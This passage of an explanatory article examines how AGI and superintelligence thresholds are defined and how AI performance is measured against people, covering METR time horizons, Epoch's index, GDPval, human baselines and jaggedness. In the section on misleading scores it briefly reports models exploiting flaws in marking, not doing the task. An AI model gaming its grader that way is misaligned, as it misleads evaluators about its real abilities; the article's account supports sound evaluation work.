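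Scattered failures can also keep a machine from fully doing many jobs. If a machine can do 95% of tasks and each job consists of 20 tasks picked at random, it can do every task in only about 36% of jobs. This overstates the difficulty somewhat, since employers can redesign jobs and give all the leftover tasks to a few people.

The order of the two "almost alls" also matters. Suppose "almost all" means 90%, and there are 100 people and 100 tasks. Everyone beats the machine at ten of the tasks. At each of the other 90, ten people beat it, and these wins are spread evenly, so each person has nine of them. At 90% of tasks, then, the machine beats 90% of people, so the phrase is true if it is judged task by task. But each person beats the machine at 19 tasks, so it beats nobody at 90% of tasks, and the phrase is false if it means that almost every person loses to the machine at almost every task.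 Amodei's wording allows either reading, while Morris and colleagues use the task-by-task one.

### The published thresholds

Morris and colleagues define five levels of performance. An "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Exceptional" the 99th. "Superhuman" means better than everyone. A system can reach a level in one narrow area, as Deep Blue reached Exceptional in chess, but it counts as AGI only if it reaches a level across most cognitive tasks.

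Amodei's Davos phrase comes closest to Exceptional AGI, provided that his "almost all humans" are people with the relevant skill. It is less clear how many tasks "most" requires. Morris and colleagues expect a very high percentage but probably not 100%, because individual people don't perform consistently across all tasks either. They also judge a system by what it can do, not by whether anyone uses it, so laws or public distrust can't keep a system from qualifying.

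In OpenAI's 2018 charter, AGI means "highly autonomous systems" that do better than people at most work with economic value. Morris and colleagues think this matches their Exceptional level. That seems generous, since a machine that beat the median worker in most jobs would fit the wording just as well. Morris and colleagues also object that some tasks that take intelligence, such as art and emotional understanding, have no clear economic value. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) credits the charter with naming a comparison group, human workers in an occupation. But the charter leaves open where one occupation ends and another begins, how good the work must be, how much supervision the machine may have, and what it may cost.

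AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, has the strictest wording about tasks. It defines high-level machine intelligence as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asks respondents to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. The definition has no "almost", so machines would not meet it if human workers were still better or cheaper at even one of the remaining tasks.

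The same surveys ask about "full automation of labor", the point at which people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than humans. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives the instruction to respondents as "Think feasibility, not adoption". If machines could do every task better and more cheaply, they could presumably do every occupation too. Yet the researchers' average forecasts for these two milestones were about 70 years apart, so at least one set of answers probably reflects the question's wording more than a settled view of the future.

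"High-level machine intelligence" has looser definitions elsewhere. In GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, part of a survey of the public, machines need only beat the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) quotes another definition, in which machines can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human. Forecasts of "high-level machine intelligence" are comparable only if they use the same definition.

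The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, sets a higher standard of skill. Its "top-expert-dominating AI" is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* sets nearly the same standard for "full" AGI and points out that no human meets it, because nobody is a top expert at everything. A machine could meet this standard without beating the best person at any task. It would still be better overall than any individual, since people who excel at one thing are ordinary at most others.

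The 2026 DeepMind report by Genewein and colleagues sets a far higher bar for superintelligence. On virtually any task, a superintelligence would reliably do better than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about the size of a whole research field, working on it for ten years. It would also take perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

The imaginary experts have only the technology of 2010 because better tools make people more capable, and a standard based on what people can do would otherwise keep rising. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and giving it the task, which they couldn't do in ten years with 2010 technology. The condition makes the definition coherent, but nobody will ever run the test. The nearest substitute is to see whether an AI can solve a problem that a real field has failed to solve for decades, though a solution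 would cover only one task.

Genewein and colleagues also consider a "human obsolescence" definition, under which an AI is superintelligent if it performs virtually as well alone as with a large group of people. If adding ten grandmasters to a chess program didn't help it win more games, people would be obsolete at chess in this sense. This bar may be even higher, since people might find ways to improve on an AI's work long after it had surpassed them. Genewein and colleagues prefer their first definition, partly because "obsolescence" could wrongly suggest that people are no longer needed. Even if people could no longer improve the AI's thinking, they would still be needed to use it for things they find worthwhile.

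| Threshold | Which people | Which tasks | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptional AGI (Morris and colleagues) | 99th percentile of adults with the skill | Most cognitive tasks, including learning | None on actual use |
| OpenAI's charter | "Humans" | Most economically valuable work | High autonomy |
| High-level machine intelligence (AI Impacts) | Human workers | Every task, unless being human is itself an advantage | Unaided and cheaper |
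| Top-expert-dominating AI (AI Futures Project) | Top experts | Virtually all cognitive tasks | None stated |
| Superintelligence (Genewein and colleagues) | Tens of thousands of experts with ten years and 2010 technology | Virtually all tasks | About ten times faster |

### Changing the list afterwards

Suppose a company tests its AI model on ten tasks, and the model beats people at eight. The company then decides that the other two weren't really cognitive tasks, which raises the score from 80% to 100%. A critic instead adds five tasks that the model fails to the original ten, which lowers the score to 8 out of 15, or 53%. Both may have sensible reasons for changing the list, but neither change affects what the model can do.

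Aguilera Briones offers a framework for judging claims that AGI has arrived, and two of its five scored criteria address this problem. The generality criterion favors definitions that fix the range of abilities before anyone sees the results, or that require success on tasks for which nobody prepared the system. The stability criterion favors definitions whose rule changes are recorded and apply only to later results. Definitions of the form "better than humans at many tasks" score low on both, because the person making the claim can add or remove tasks afterwards. They also score low on a third criterion, which requires a definition to specify "which human, at what".

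Aguilera Briones applies the framework to an argument common in 2023–2025, that AI models were already AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) also uses a well-educated adult as its standard, but it requires an AI to match that adult across ten broad areas of ability. The popular argument lets the speaker choose the tasks, and the models of the time passed if the choice was favourable. They failed to match the adult in all ten areas, mainly because they couldn't store lasting memories.

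Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring alone, so the individual marks are weak evidence, but the problem with the list is real and affects both sides. Defenders of the popular argument reply that if a system already does most of what an educated adult does for a living, demanding human-style memory unfairly changes the standard. Aguilera Briones accepts that this reply has some merit, but treats it as a case for a different definition, which people should make openly.

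Such disagreements explain why OpenAI got a mixed reception in September 2026 when it said that AGI may have arrived or become imminent with Astra. Musser quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who thinks AGI came years earlier, "when we started to have language". Agüera y Arcas judges a model by the range of things it can attempt. Joscha Bach, another pioneer of the field, says that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the entire internet first. New results from Astra would not settle their disagreement, because they are applying different tests.

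Developers can train for a fixed list of tasks, however, so Morris and colleagues want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. The rules can still be stable if the testers settle in advance how they will pick new tasks. For instance, they could draw 50 at random every year from a broad register of things people do, then score people, old models and new models on each version.

### Combining the scores

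Even with a settled list, someone has to turn many results into one verdict. Suppose an AI scores 90, 90, 90 and 10 on four abilities, and another scores 60 on each. Which is more capable overall depends on the rule:

| Rule | 90, 90, 90, 10 | 60, 60, 60, 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean: add the scores and divide by four | 70 | 60 |
| Geometric mean: multiply them and take the fourth root | 52 | 60 |
| Harmonic mean: four divided by the sum of 1/score | 30 | 60 |
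| Minimum: take the lowest score | 10 | 60 |

The uneven AI is ahead on the mean and behind on everything else. All four rules belong to one family, with the formula

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p),

where the s are the scores and p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. Setting p to 1 gives the ordinary mean, and −1 gives the harmonic mean. The formula approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p falls without limit.

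The choice of rule also affects which improvements raise the score most. Adding ten points to either a 90 or the 10 raises the mean to 72.5. But the geometric mean rises from 52 to only 53 if the points go to a 90, and to 62 if they go to the 10.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) argues that the mean is too forgiving, because nobody would call a mind general if it lacked memory or perception altogether. The paper's measure averages M(p) over all p from −1 to 1, which gives the uneven AI in the example a score of about 51.

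Fourati took the ten ability scores that *A Definition of AGI* had published for two older OpenAI models and combined them in each way. By the arithmetic mean, GPT-4 scores 27 and GPT-5 scores 58, which is more than half the score of a well-educated adult. GPT-5 scores much lower by the other methods, with a geometric mean of 16, a harmonic mean of 0 and a score of 24 on Fourati's measure, mainly because it got a zero for storing long-term memories. When Fourati raised that zero to 30 and left the other scores alone, the overall result improved substantially.

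The figure of 16 should be treated with some caution because it depends on how Fourati handles zeros. A single zero score makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a very small number. A number a thousand times larger would still be tiny, but it would have doubled GPT-5's geometric mean to about 32, because the tenth root of 1,000 is about 2. Fourati also argues that 24 is more realistic than 58 because GPT-5 scored 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, one of Chollet's puzzle benchmarks. But a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of human ability are different quantities, so their closeness is weak evidence that 24 is more realistic.

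Other researchers give more weight to an AI's weakest abilities. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) scores each family of abilities by the AI's worst result in it, and grants a level only if every family passes its own threshold. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) uses a "soft" minimum, in which the weakest abilities count most but the others still have some effect. The AI models it examined were strong in language and factual memory, and weak at planning actions and keeping track of objects out of sight.

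The right rule for combining scores across tasks depends on whether someone else can cover for an AI's weaknesses. If a firm can send every task to whichever worker does it best, an AI's failure at one task doesn't affect the others, and a mean weighted by each task's importance is reasonable. If one worker must do everything, as on a solo mission to a remote station, the minimum is a better measure.

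Amodei's phrase amounts to another rule, counting the tasks at which the AI is ahead. If people score 50 on each of the four abilities, the uneven AI beats them at three and the balanced one at all four. The count ignores the size of each win or loss, so losing narrowly counts the same as being unable to do the task at all.

### Why people could still have work

Even if AI became better than every person at every task, people could still have useful work to do. Suppose an AI can produce 100 reports or 20 designs in an hour, while a person can produce 2 reports or 1 design. The AI is 50 times as fast at reports and 20 times as fast at designs. But it gives up 5 reports for each design it makes, while the person gives up only 2.

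If the AI makes one fewer design and writes 5 more reports, while the person makes that design and writes 2 fewer reports, together they produce the same number of designs and 3 more reports. The person is worse at both jobs but gives up fewer reports to make a design, which economists call a comparative advantage in design.

The argument works only while AI time is scarce. One design takes the AI three minutes, so an hour of the person's work saves three minutes of AI time. If the owner can start another copy of the AI for next to nothing, the AI can produce the design without giving up any reports, and those three minutes are worth almost nothing. Working with people also takes AI time. If the AI needs four minutes to brief the person and check the design, it spends a minute more than it would have spent doing the design itself, even if the person works for free.

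This also limits the person's wage. No employer would pay more for an hour of the person's work than the price of the three minutes of AI time it saves. If an AI hour costs $100, the limit is $5, and if it costs $1, the limit is 5 cents. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold per year. If that continued, a $100 AI hour would cost about 10 cents after five years, and the person could earn at most half a cent an hour. Genewein and colleagues note that costs could fall more slowly if useful work comes to require larger models, or if companies use most of the new computing power for research.

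Half a cent is less bad than it sounds, because reports and designs would be cheaper too. At the AI's prices, an hour's pay would still buy five reports, more than the two the person could write in that time. But if rent and food don't become cheaper at the same rate, the person could have a job and still be unable to afford either.

Recent economic models of AGI give similar results. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) summarises economist Pascual Restrepo's analysis, in which AI can do any human task given enough computing power. A person's wage then approaches the cost of the computing power needed to replicate their work. As computing power grows, labour's share of total income approaches zero because the economy grows much more than the value of human work does.

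*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* then drops the assumption that all tasks are equally hard to automate. Physical skills that people find easy, such as moving about and handling objects, may take far more computation than mathematics does. If automating some essential physical tasks would take too much of the available computing power, people keep doing them for a long time and labour keeps a share of income. That share could last indefinitely if computing power stops growing, or if machines can't do those tasks however much computing power they have.

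Wages and labour's share of income can also move in opposite directions. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), the outcome depends on σ, which measures how easily employers can substitute AI for labour. More AI reduces labour's share if σ is above 1, but it reduces wages only if σ is above 1/α, where α is the share of income that goes to ordinary capital, such as buildings. If α is one third, that threshold is 3. With σ at 2, an economy might grow from 100 to 200 while labour's income grows from 60 to 80, so workers would earn a third more but their share would fall from 60% to 40%. With σ at 5, more AI would lower their pay as well. AI being better than almost all humans at almost all tasks doesn't determine σ, so we can't predict from that alone whether wages would rise or fall.

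## How do researchers compare machines with people?

The most direct way to check either claim would be to give a large sample of people and an AI model the same broad set of tasks under the same conditions. That would be slow and expensive, so researchers mostly use partial substitutes. They give AI models the kinds of tests psychologists give people, measure tasks by how long they take a person, combine scores from many benchmarks into one number, or ask experts to judge finished work without knowing who made it.

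### Tests borrowed from psychology

*A Definition of AGI*, the 2025 paper that sets the standard at a well-educated adult, takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists developed that theory by applying factor analysis, the technique they use to measure *g*, to a century of test results. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors use ten broad abilities from it, each worth 10% of a total score, and define AGI as a score of 100%. They divide each broad ability into narrower ones. General knowledge, for instance, consists of common sense, science, social science, history and culture, worth 2% each. A tester asks the AI model questions, such as whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread, and awards the points for each narrow ability the model shows.

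| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Fourati's arithmetic mean for GPT-5 was 58, one point above this total. In August 2026 the website of *A Definition of AGI* still showed scores for only these two models, so 57% is a 2025 figure and doesn't measure the state of AI now.

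The scale also stops at the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-5 already has all ten points for mathematics, and a model that proved theorems no person could prove would get the same ten. The score can show that AI has matched an educated adult, but not how far ahead AI is, which is what Altman's claim is about.

Google DeepMind's researchers have a different complaint. They say that existing efforts, among which they mention this one, lack robust comparisons with human performance. Their own framework, from March 2026, has ten faculties too. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. The testing then goes as follows:

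1. Give the AI several tasks for each faculty, in different formats and at different levels of difficulty. The tasks should be "held out", meaning that their developers keep them private so that the AI can't have seen the answers in training, and an independent party should check them.
2. Give the same tasks to a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They get the same instructions, the same answer format and the same tools as the AI.
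3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of the people the AI outperforms.

The result is ten percentages. An AI at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample at every kind of thinking on the list. This is close to Amodei's Davos claim, except that it leaves out physical work and specialist skills.

The 99th percentile is also hard to measure. A random sample of 100 people has about a 37% chance (0.99 to the power of 100) of including nobody from the top 1% of the population. With 1,000 people the chance is negligible, but someone has to recruit them all and test them on dozens of tasks. Google's paper shows profiles of hypothetical systems only, and the researchers were still working with other academics to build the tests. They found large gaps in existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

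Both frameworks assume that a test measures the same thing in a machine as in a person. Someone who can repeat a long string of digits probably has a good working memory, and psychologists have checked that this goes with other abilities. An AI model may still have the digits in its input, so repeating them is more like copying. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, point out that until researchers have checked what such tests predict for AI, it is difficult to tell whether a high or low score will matter in practical work. (This Altman is Dan Altman of Google DeepMind.)

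### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives models tasks and measures each task by how long it takes a skilled person, which avoids the question of mental faculties. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Models are typically several times faster than a person on the tasks they complete, so a model with a two-hour horizon doesn't need two hours to finish a two-hour task.

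METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. Professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, attempt a task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.
2. The AI model attempts the task six times, using software that lets it run programs and see the results.
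3. After doing this for well over a hundred tasks, METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of task length.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

The curve has a simple form. If h is the 50% horizon and t is the length of a task, then

odds of success = (h / t)^b,

where b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The odds are 1 at 50% success (one success per failure), 4 at 80%, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%.

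METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, are 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80%. The 80% horizon is thus about a tenth of the 50% one. For the curve to pass through both points, b has to be about 0.6, and the same curve then gives the horizon for any other success rate:

| Success rate | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
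| 50% | 12 hours | METR |
| 80% | 70 minutes | METR |
| 95% | about 5 minutes | Extending the curve |
| 99% | about 20 seconds | Extending the curve |

So the model with the headline figure of 12 hours succeeds 19 times in 20 only on tasks of about five minutes. The last two rows are rough, though. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

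Another analysis also gives reason to doubt the five-minute figure. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty mostly does rise this way, but it hardly rises at all between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. If half-hour tasks are scarcely harder for AI than two-minute ones, a small change in the success rate could move the 95% horizon from one end of that range to the other. It also means that extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

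Which model ranks higher can depend on the success rate required. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate, compared with 2 hours 53 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. At an 80% success rate, the OpenAI model was ahead, with 32 minutes to Claude's 27.

A model with a 50% success rate falls somewhere between doing half of the tasks perfectly every time and having an even chance at each one. METR looked at how GPT-5, which has a horizon of a little over two hours, did on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. The model always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and succeeded on some attempts at the rest and failed on others. An employer could learn which tasks to give it and get a much better success rate than 50%.

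People also fail at the tasks used to measure AI time horizons, so a 12-hour horizon is not necessarily the point where people start to beat the machine. According to a review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's testers sometimes gave up, submitted wrong answers or ran out of time after eight hours, and METR averaged only the successful times. If half the professionals fail at a task, an AI model that succeeds half the time is as good as they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

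In the same analysis, ErnestScribbler examined errors in the human times. If METR's testers were consistently faster or slower than typical professionals, by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3. A 12-hour horizon could then really be about 5 hours or 28 hours. But the rate of growth changed by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried, because an error that affects all models equally doesn't change how quickly they improve. This wouldn't hold if METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check.

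So the trend is better supported than any single figure. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. For models released since 2023, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 131 days, or a little over four months.

It is less clear whether the trend holds for ordinary work. METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a computer can mark them, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that nobody has written down. METR's testers also start with no knowledge of the project, so a "two-hour" task may take much less than two hours for an employee who knows the project well.

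Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own research work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the real horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives the real horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Some of the gap may come from the difference between newcomers and insiders, and some from staff judging success more strictly than an automatic marker does. But the gap is too large to ignore when using METR horizons to make claims about jobs.

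### One scale for many benchmarks

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score for each AI model. Simply averaging percentages wouldn't work, because some benchmarks are much harder than others and most models have taken only some of them. The original method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* set out, estimates a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark at the same time. It looks for the values that best fit

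expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where a describes how sharply a benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it.

Suppose one benchmark has difficulty 140, another has difficulty 160, and a is 0.1 for both. A model with capability 150 should get 73% on the easier one and 27% on the harder one. The index therefore gives the same rating, 150, to a model that took only the easier benchmark and scored 73% and a model that took only the harder one and scored 27%. This works only if enough other models have taken both benchmarks to show how much harder the second one is.

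*The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 set the record in November 2026 with a score of 174, beating GPT-6 Astra's 169. Epoch AI had just switched to a Bayesian statistical method. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) says this method gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and a direct comparison of any two models. For example, Astra has a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

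The single score doesn't show differences between fields. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee used an earlier reading of the score, which was 166 for Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1. Astra scored a record 170 on mathematics benchmarks, but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167.

A score of 174 doesn't by itself show how a model compares with people. The scale's units are arbitrary. The original version set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and placed other models relative to them. It has no mark for an average adult or a Nobel laureate. To add one, people would have to take the same benchmarks, and *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* relied on technical and scientific questions for its estimates of subject experts and Fields medallists. A chart that showed AI passing "humans" on such a scale would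 only show it passing some people at answering exam questions. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that neither of the index's top two models met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

The size of a gap is hard to interpret too. Fable 5.2's score of 174 is 3% higher than Astra's 169, but that doesn't make it 3% more capable, just as 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability doesn't even have a scale like Celsius, where every degree is the same size. Going from 80 to 85 on a benchmark might be a small improvement in what a model can do, while going from 85 to 90 might be a huge one. If that's right, benchmark scores are decent evidence about which of two models is better, but weak evidence about how fast AI is improving or how far it is from the best people.

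### Blind comparison of finished work

A legal brief or a nursing care plan has no known right answer, unlike most benchmark questions, so the natural test is to ask another lawyer or nurse whether it's any good. OpenAI's GDPval (Patwardhan et al., 2025) does this for 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the American economy.

OpenAI recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. They wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and an experienced professional completed each one. The AI model was given the same request and files. Another expert in that occupation then compared the two results without being told which was which, and picked the better one or called it a tie. On a subset of 220 tasks, experts rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original study, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. In December 2025 OpenAI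 reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2. Both models are old by the standards of late 2026.

Of the four methods, this one comes closest to Amodei's claim, since it compares an AI with skilled people doing their own jobs. But a figure of 71% can describe very different situations. The AI could always beat 71% of professionals and always lose to the rest, which would leave it far from beating 99% of them. Or all professionals could be about equally good, and the AI could beat each of them 71% of the time, which would make it better on average than every one of them. GDPval usually has one person's work for each task, so its results don't distinguish these cases. Ties also count in the AI's favour, so a model that exactly equalled every professional would score 100%.

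When two experts compared the same pair of documents, they agreed only about 71% of the time, and a judge may recognise an AI's style even without a label. The tasks also come with all their instructions and files at the start, whereas much of a real job is finding out what the client wants and noticing when that changes.

### Who the humans are

Researchers compare a machine with a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. Choosing a different group, or testing it under different conditions, can change whether the machine counts as "human-level" or "superhuman".

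The number of people tested matters most when it is small. Suppose five people take a test and score 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100. Their average is 80, but with so few people, the true average for the group they come from could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 100. An AI model that scores 90 therefore might not be better than the average person in that group, even though it beat the average of these five.

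Motivation also affects how well people score. Someone paid the same for right and wrong answers has a good reason to hurry, while an AI model puts as much effort into question 400 as into question 1. METR paid its testers extra for speed or success. These incentives are sensible, but they conflict, because someone who rushes for the speed bonus may fail a task they could have completed in another hour.

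Reviews suggest that many human baselines are too weak to support the claims based on them. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues examined two popular sets of language tests on which AI had apparently overtaken people. They found that the people had often answered only a small sample of the questions while the AI answered all of them, that researchers often hadn't reported how much they paid the participants, and that some of the official answers were wrong. A person who answered such a question correctly lost a point, while an AI trained on data with the same errors could learn to repeat them.

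*Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) checked 115 human baselines against a list of good practices. It concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support robust comparisons between people and AI. This doesn't mean that claims of superhuman performance are generally false. If an AI model proves a theorem that mathematicians have failed to prove for a century, the comparison doesn't require a human baseline. Weak baselines are a problem for narrower leads, such as 91% for the machine against 89% for "humans".

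### Measuring jaggedness

Researchers call an AI model "jagged" when it performs like an expert on some tasks and fails at others that most people find easy. People's abilities are also uneven, so Morris and colleagues compare a model with people task by task. Under this method, a model with the same strengths and weaknesses as people counts as smooth.

For each task, they take the model's score x, the human average μ, and the human standard deviation σ, which measures how widely people's scores are spread. The model's standing is

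z = (x − μ) / σ,

so z = 2 means two standard deviations above the average person. They cut off anything above 3 or below −3, because otherwise a single enormous lead, as a calculator would have in arithmetic, would swamp everything else. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the z values across tasks.

Their example uses two Google models and two tasks: the AIME 2025 mathematics exam and a set of Chollet's visual puzzles.

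| Model | Mathematics: score and z | Visual puzzles: score and z | Average z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 6.24 | 64.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 (z = 1.99) | 41% (z = −1.02) | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 (z = 2.29) | 75% (z = 0.47) | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, J is half the distance between the z values. The newer model is better at both tasks, and it is less jagged because it improved more at its weaker one. Morris and colleagues offer this as an illustration of the method, and two tasks are far too few to show that AI in general is becoming less jagged.

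In this example, J also depends heavily on the human baseline. AIME is for strong mathematics students who have qualified to take it, so 6.24 is the average of a select group. Ordinary adults would do much worse. If they were the baseline and both models reached the cut-off of 3, the same models would look more jagged, with J at 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.27 for Gemini 3 Pro.

J measures how uneven a model's performance is across tasks, not how good it is. A model that is one standard deviation worse than people at everything has a J of 0, and so does one that is two standard deviations better at everything. J also becomes less informative as models improve, because scores are cut off at 3. A model that is 4 standard deviations ahead of people on one task and 40 ahead on another gets a 3 for each, so its performance counts as perfectly even. That may be acceptable for someone who wants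 to know where a model will perform badly, but J would be a poor guide to how far performance can exceed that of the best people.

### Scores that mislead

Even a fair comparison can go wrong if a model's score doesn't reflect its ability. The most familiar cause is contamination, when test questions and answers end up in a model's training data. A student who has memorised last year's exam paper will do well on it without understanding the subject. AI companies train on text from much of the internet, where people post and discuss public benchmarks, so Google's researchers want private tests. Because outsiders can't check a private test for mistakes, the researchers also want an independent party to audit it.

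Another cause is the software around the model, which gives it tools and controls how it works through a task. When METR changed this software in 2026, the estimated horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes on the same tasks, while GPT-4o's fell from 9 to 6. Much of these changes was probably due to chance. But GPT-4o and o3 had significantly higher success rates with the old software, so the choice of software affects some models more than others.

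Google's researchers favour testing a model together with its tools, because they think separating the two will become increasingly impractical. They admit that this is a bit like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Testing the whole system also makes comparison with people harder, because psychologists usually don't let the people they test use such tools. If only the AI has a search engine, the result reflects the search engine as much as any difference in intelligence.

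A model can also get a high score by exploiting a flaw in the marking instead of doing the task. METR therefore uses its staff, AI models and keyword searches to look for suspicious attempts. Several people then review those attempts and correct the scores. This process takes time, and any cheating it misses makes AI look better than it is. Other errors make AI look worse, for example when a task is broken or a model reaches its text limit before it can finish.

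### Why measurement is getting harder

A test is saturated, and no longer useful, when the best models pass nearly all of it. METR's tests are close to saturation. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end of that range is about 12 times the lower end. METR later warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

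A lack of hard tasks limits METR's measurements. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in its January 2026 set would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. The times for the other 26 were estimates. Changing the set of tasks raised GPT-5's time horizon by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%.

Other groups have the same problem. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measured how well Astra does when it has to answer without writing out its reasoning. Astra came close to saturating the tasks, so the paper could only place its time horizon between 8 minutes and an hour. The researchers' earlier median forecast was that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028.

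METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks. According to Faisal, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold per year, compared with a little over threefold when it doubled every seven months.

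But the human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates, because timing people on long tasks takes so much work. If three experts each spend a month on a task, timing 30 such tasks takes seven and a half years of skilled work. At the current rate, models would go from one-week tasks to one-month tasks in about seven months. METR can finish the testing faster by hiring more people, but few experts are free for a month, and some will fail or give up. As tasks get longer, the comparison is likely to depend more on guesses about how long a person would have taken.

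Some important tasks are also hard to grade. METR asked AI models to design new AI tests that its own researchers could use, and its staff graded the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The article also reports some progress. A year earlier METR had rated every model's designs "clearly below the bar", and Claude Opus 5.5 has now reached "borderline above the bar". But METR has too few tasks of this kind to predict how quickly models will improve at them.

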